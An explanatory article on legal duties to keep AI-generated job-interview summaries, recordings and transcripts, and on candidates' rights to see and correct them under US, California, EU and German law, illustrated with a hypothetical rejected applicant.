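If an employer keeps the AI summary of an interview but deletes the recording and transcript, a candidate who thinks the summary is wrong has little evidence beyond her own memory. American rules probably require the employer to keep whatever it has saved for at least a year, or four years in California. Data protection law and lawsuits over recording without consent push employers to delete these records sooner. A rejected candidate can normally get a copy of her file within a month in the EU, but in most of the United States she would have to sue for it.

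A transcript kept without the audio would show what the summary left out but not what the software misheard.

### What employers must keep

The main federal rule, 29 CFR 1602.14, requires employers to keep "any personnel or employment record made or kept by an employer" for one year from the date of the record or of the personnel action, whichever is later (eCFR, *Preservation of records made or kept*). The rule doesn't mention audio, transcripts or summaries, but its list of examples, which includes application forms and other hiring records, is expressly incomplete. The equivalent rule for apprenticeships, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Preservation of records made or kept*, names "records of interviews with applicants" and sets a two-year retention period.

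Neither rule requires anyone to record an interview, so an employer whose software transcribes live and never saves the audio has no recording to keep. If the software saves the audio, transcribes it and deletes it an hour later, the employer has arguably made a record and destroyed it too early. The employer could reply that the file was only a temporary step in producing the transcript.

Some recordings may exist without the employer's knowledge, and an employer can't preserve a file it doesn't know about. PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) describes portable recorders that work offline and upload the audio later. Blocking notetakers on company laptops doesn't stop a recruiter from using one of these recorders.

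If a candidate such as Dana files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant personnel records, including those about other candidates for the same position, until the case is over. The deadline for a charge under Title VII is 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, so an employer that follows the one-year rule should still have the records when the charge arrives.

California's rules are more specific and set a longer retention period. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep hiring records for four years, including "automated-decision system data". Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers data used in or resulting from the system and data used to customise it for a particular employer. A transcript is data used in the system, a summary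 is data resulting from it, and an interview template is data used to customise it. Mondaq's *California's New AI and Automated Decision Rules* says the four years run from the date of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later.

The employer's duty to keep records also extends to selection criteria and other records that deal with an employment practice and affect an applicant. That duty could therefore cover a notetaker's files even if a vendor successfully argued that the notetaker resembles word processing software, which the regulation excludes if it makes no employment decision. The vendor may have no duty to keep anything. According to Littler's *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, the final text dropped a retention requirement for anyone who merely sells or provides such a system. If the vendor's default setting deletes audio after 30 days, the employer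 has to change the setting or download the files.

The EU's AI Act is narrower and requires high-risk systems, which include those intended to evaluate job candidates, to log events automatically while they run. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A notetaker vendor may claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Even if the duties apply, a log might show only that the software produced a summary at 3:14 p.m., but not what Dana said.

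The table shows how far each duty probably reaches, assuming that the employer or its vendor saved the item in the first place.

| Item | Federal one-year rule | California four-year rule | EU AI Act logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not required |
| Transcript | Probably covered | Very likely covered | Not required |
| Summary the manager read | Very likely covered | Very likely covered | Not necessarily |
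| Template or prompt | Unclear | Very likely covered | Not necessarily |
| Recruiter's edits | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not necessarily |

The edits matter because they can show whether the software or a person caused an omission. If the software wrote "Dana has the certificate" and the recruiter deleted the line, a file with only the final version would not show the deletion.

### Why employers delete recordings

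Storage costs are a poor reason not to keep interview recordings. At 32 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, a 45-minute interview takes up about 11 megabytes, and 10,000 interviews would fit on an ordinary laptop.

The legal reasons are stronger. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and, in a slightly different version, in the UK, lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purpose. An interview recording may also contain remarks about health, family or a former boss, and leaking it would do more damage than leaking a half-page summary. ABC News reports that people often don't know where notetaker companies store their data or for how long, and that some companies resell data from these tools or train models on confidential transcripts.

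Recording a conversation without permission can be illegal. US federal law generally allows recording if one participant consents, but California requires everyone's consent for a confidential conversation and lets people claim $5,000 per violation. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, a man who had no Otter account alleges that Otter's notetaker recorded him in a meeting without his consent and that the company used such recordings to train its software.

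Illinois's biometric privacy law requires a company to get written permission before it collects a person's voiceprint. The company must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, an Illinois woman accuses another notetaker company of collecting meeting participants' voiceprints without meeting these requirements.

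These suits give a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend deleting everything once the summary is ready, but the employer can keep the audio and delete only the voiceprints, or switch off voice identification. Deleting the audio doesn't undo a recording made without consent, and it may destroy the employer's proof that the candidate agreed to be recorded.

### A retention policy that satisfies both sides

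The GDPR lets an employer keep data that it needs to meet a legal duty or defend a claim, but for no longer than necessary. The employer can therefore base its deletion date on the deadlines for bringing claims.

Suppose a German employer rejects Dana on 1 March 2027. Under German equality law, she generally has two months to make a written discrimination claim and three more to sue, which takes her to 1 August. Allowing a month for the court papers to arrive, the employer could delete the file on 1 September. An American employer would have to keep it until at least 1 March 2028, and one in California until 1 March 2031. A company that hires in all three places needs a separate retention period for each, because applying California's four years to everyone would be hard to justify in Germany.

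A workable policy might look like this:

1. Before the interview, tell the candidate about the recording and the summary, and ask for consent where the law requires it. If she refuses, have a person take notes.
2. Switch off voiceprints, or delete them as soon as the transcript shows who said what.
3. Save the audio, the transcript, the template and each version of the summary, including the one the manager read.
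4. After the decision, move everything to a locked folder that only one or two people can open.
5. Delete the whole set on the same day, unless someone has complained or a claim seems likely.

The fifth step prevents the worst outcome, in which the summary is kept after its source is gone. If an employer can't keep the audio for long, it could send the candidate the summary within a few days and invite corrections while somebody can still check them. Few candidates would object, and their corrections would catch some errors before the manager decides.

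### Rights to see and correct a summary

Under the GDPR, a candidate can ask for a copy of the personal data an employer holds about her. The employer has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the copy must faithfully reproduce the data, so a letter describing the file isn't enough. The employer may need to protect other people's privacy, for example by removing a remark about a colleague, but that rarely justifies withholding the whole recording.

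She can also have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The most useful precedent is *Nowak* (2017). A trainee accountant in Ireland asked to see his failed exam, and the Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. He couldn't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers, but the court accepted that a record could be inaccurate if, for instance, part of his answers had gone missing. It also held that accuracy depends on what the data is for.

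By the same reasoning, Dana couldn't rewrite a poor answer after the interview. She could object to a summary that left out an important part of a good answer, since the summary is meant to show a manager what she said. The employer might reply that every summary leaves things out, so she would have to explain why the missing fact mattered for this job. If the manager wrote "not persuasive", she could add a statement disagreeing, but she probably couldn't make him change his opinion.

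The right to contest a decision is narrower. Under the GDPR, it covers only decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice applied the rule to a credit score because lenders relied heavily on it, even though they made the final decision. The same reasoning might cover a summary that ends with a recommendation the manager always follows, but probably not a plain account of the interview. The UK has since loosened its restrictions on automated decisions but kept the right to contest them. Its test is now whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

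People can use these rights only if they know the record exists, so the Home Office's failure to tell asylum applicants about its summaries matters.

The US has no general federal equivalent for job applicants. California's privacy law comes closest, with rights to see, correct and delete personal data. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $25 million or data on more than 100,000 people, according to ADP's *California’s New Rules For Automated Employment Decision Systems* (2025). From January 2027, these businesses must also offer an opt-out, with some exceptions, when technology replaces human judgement in a hiring decision. According to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, nominal human review won't exempt an employer from these rules. The employer would probably be exempt if a manager read the summary and made up her own mind.

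Other states mostly require notice. Since January, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The state proposed rules requiring employers to name the AI product and its purpose, but withdrew them in June. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act in May and replaced it with narrower notice and disclosure duties, which start in January 2027.

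### The suit against Eightfold

A pending case could give American applicants stronger rights. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law, regulates companies that sell reports about people, such as credit bureaus and background checkers. When an employer uses such a report, the applicant must authorise it in writing, receive notice before the employer rejects her because of it, and have a way to see the report and dispute mistakes (New England Biz Law Update, 2026). The advance notice is especially valuable because she could correct an error while the job was still open.

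On 20 January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software assesses applicants for large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among its customers. They allege that Eightfold secretly gathered information about them, including social media profiles and location data, and scored their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint also concerns labels such as "team player" and "introvert". Kistler and Bhaumik argue that these assessments are consumer reports and that Eightfold ignored the rules for them, a claim that doesn't require them to prove discrimination.

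Eightfold denies collecting data in this way. In a July brief summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it describes itself as a software company that neither compiles files on applicants from outside sources nor sells reports. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports this defence, arguing that an employer that runs a tool inside its own hiring system produces internal output, whereas a background checker sells a report to someone else.

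The case is now in federal court in Northern California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case in September. A ruling against Eightfold at this stage would let the case continue without deciding whether the company broke the law. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that the FCRA covers algorithmic employment scores. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the withdrawal didn't change the statute.

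Even if the applicants win, the ruling might not cover notetakers. The allegations against Eightfold centre on data from outside the application, while a notetaker typically condenses the employer's own conversation with the applicant. A vendor could also invoke an exemption for information solely about dealings between the consumer and whoever makes the report, but the exemption might not apply because the vendor didn't conduct the interview. The applicants' theory would fit a notetaker better if the software compared Dana's answers with her LinkedIn profile and sent the employer an assessment of her honesty.

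### When a summary conflicts with a recording or a witness

Published rulings on AI summaries of job interviews are hard to find, but courts have dealt with other AI-written records. In November 2025, the federal judge Sara Ellis compared immigration agents' reports on their use of force in Chicago with body camera footage. In at least one case, an agent had given ChatGPT a short sentence and some images and asked it to write the report's narrative. Ellis wrote that this use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why the reports didn't match the footage. An appeals court halted her order against the agents as too broad. Her remark about ChatGPT was in a footnote and set no rule, but it suggests how a judge may react when a recording contradicts an AI account.

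Without a recording, the decision-maker's version of an interview has an advantage, as the English Court of Appeal recognised in *Dirshe* (2005). The Home Office relied on its own written record of asylum interviews, and applicants without their own lawyer or interpreter present had no good way to challenge it. The court held that fairness required letting them tape the interview. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI summary, which leaves out far more than a written record of questions and answers.

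American federal courts generally require the original recording to prove what it contains. They accept other evidence if the original is lost, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed the original in bad faith. A dental chain might still be able to use its summary of Dana's interview if it deletes all audio after 30 days, but probably not if it deleted the recording after she complained. In either case, Dana and the recruiter could both testify from memory.

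Deleting the file may also have legal consequences. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a school board had discarded notes and ballots from its hiring process. A federal appeals court held that breaking a record-keeping rule could justify assuming that the missing documents would have hurt the board's case. Since 2015, the federal rules have allowed that assumption for electronic files only if the judge finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, so careless deletion often leads to a milder remedy.

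Regenerating the summary from the transcript wouldn't show what the manager read. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge tested an expert's use of Microsoft Copilot by asking it the same investment question on three computers, and got three slightly different answers. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence so that the court can decide whether it is reliable. Summaries vary more than calculations do, and the vendor may have changed its model since the interview.

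When an applicant claims intentional discrimination, an American court asks why the manager rejected her, so proving that the summary was wrong isn't enough. If the manager honestly believed a faulty summary, the mistake can help the employer, because it provides a reason for the rejection unrelated to her sex or race. The error would matter more in a disparate-impact case, especially if other women's summaries had similar gaps.

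Employers also can't count on keeping AI documents private. In February 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had shared them with Anthropic's Claude, according to ABC News. In the *Workday* case, a magistrate judge ruled in May that some bias tests prepared at a lawyer's direction may be confidential, but the facts about how the tools performed are not. So an employer that audits its summaries through a law firm should still expect to hand over the summaries themselves.

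### A candidate whose main qualification is missing

Suppose the dental chain requires a certificate in practice management. Dana earned hers after she sent her résumé, and she told the recruiter so in the interview. The summary leaves this out, so the hiring manager, who has read only the résumé and the summary, rejects her for lacking the certificate.

Dana should start by sending the certificate to the employer and asking someone to check the recording. She doesn't need a lawyer for this, and it might work if the job is still open. She should also ask the employer in writing to keep the audio, transcript and summary. In the US, a letter that makes a lawsuit reasonably likely can require the employer to preserve evidence even before she files a charge.

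If the job is in Ohio and the employer refuses to show her the file, she has no general right to see it. She could get it through a discrimination case, but only if she has reason to suspect discrimination, such as learning that the manager interviewed a man who had no certificate. She would have 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC. If the case reached court, she could demand her records and those of the other applicants, and check whether the software had left out men's certificates too. If she was rejected only because of carelessness, the employer has probably broken no law.

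In California, if the chain is large enough for the state's privacy law to apply, she could request her data and a correction without alleging discrimination. The employer would normally have 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. If the applicants' theory in the Eightfold case prevailed and covered the chain's notetaker, she could have seen the summary and disputed it before the chain rejected her.

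In Germany, Dana could request the recording, transcript and summary on the day of the rejection. In the same letter, she should ask the employer to restrict the data, which means keeping it but not using it for anything else. She has this right under the GDPR while the employer checks a fact she disputes, or if she needs the data for a legal claim. If the recording confirms that she mentioned the certificate, she can have the summary completed, and the employer must normally send the correction to anyone outside the company who received the old version.

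The recording might already be gone. She could still send the certificate and ask the employer to add it to her file, but she would struggle to prove that she had mentioned it. Secretly making her own recording would be a poor solution, because that is generally a crime in Germany.

An applicant who suspects discrimination shouldn't wait for her file, because the employer may take a month to reply, or sometimes three, and she has two months to file a written claim. Other candidates' records would also be harder to get than in an American lawsuit. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination.

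The employer wouldn't have to reconsider her after correcting the summary. She could claim compensation under the GDPR if she proved that a breach had caused her harm, but a missing line in a summary may not be a breach if the employer corrects it promptly. Even if she proved discrimination, German equality law would entitle her to money but not the job.
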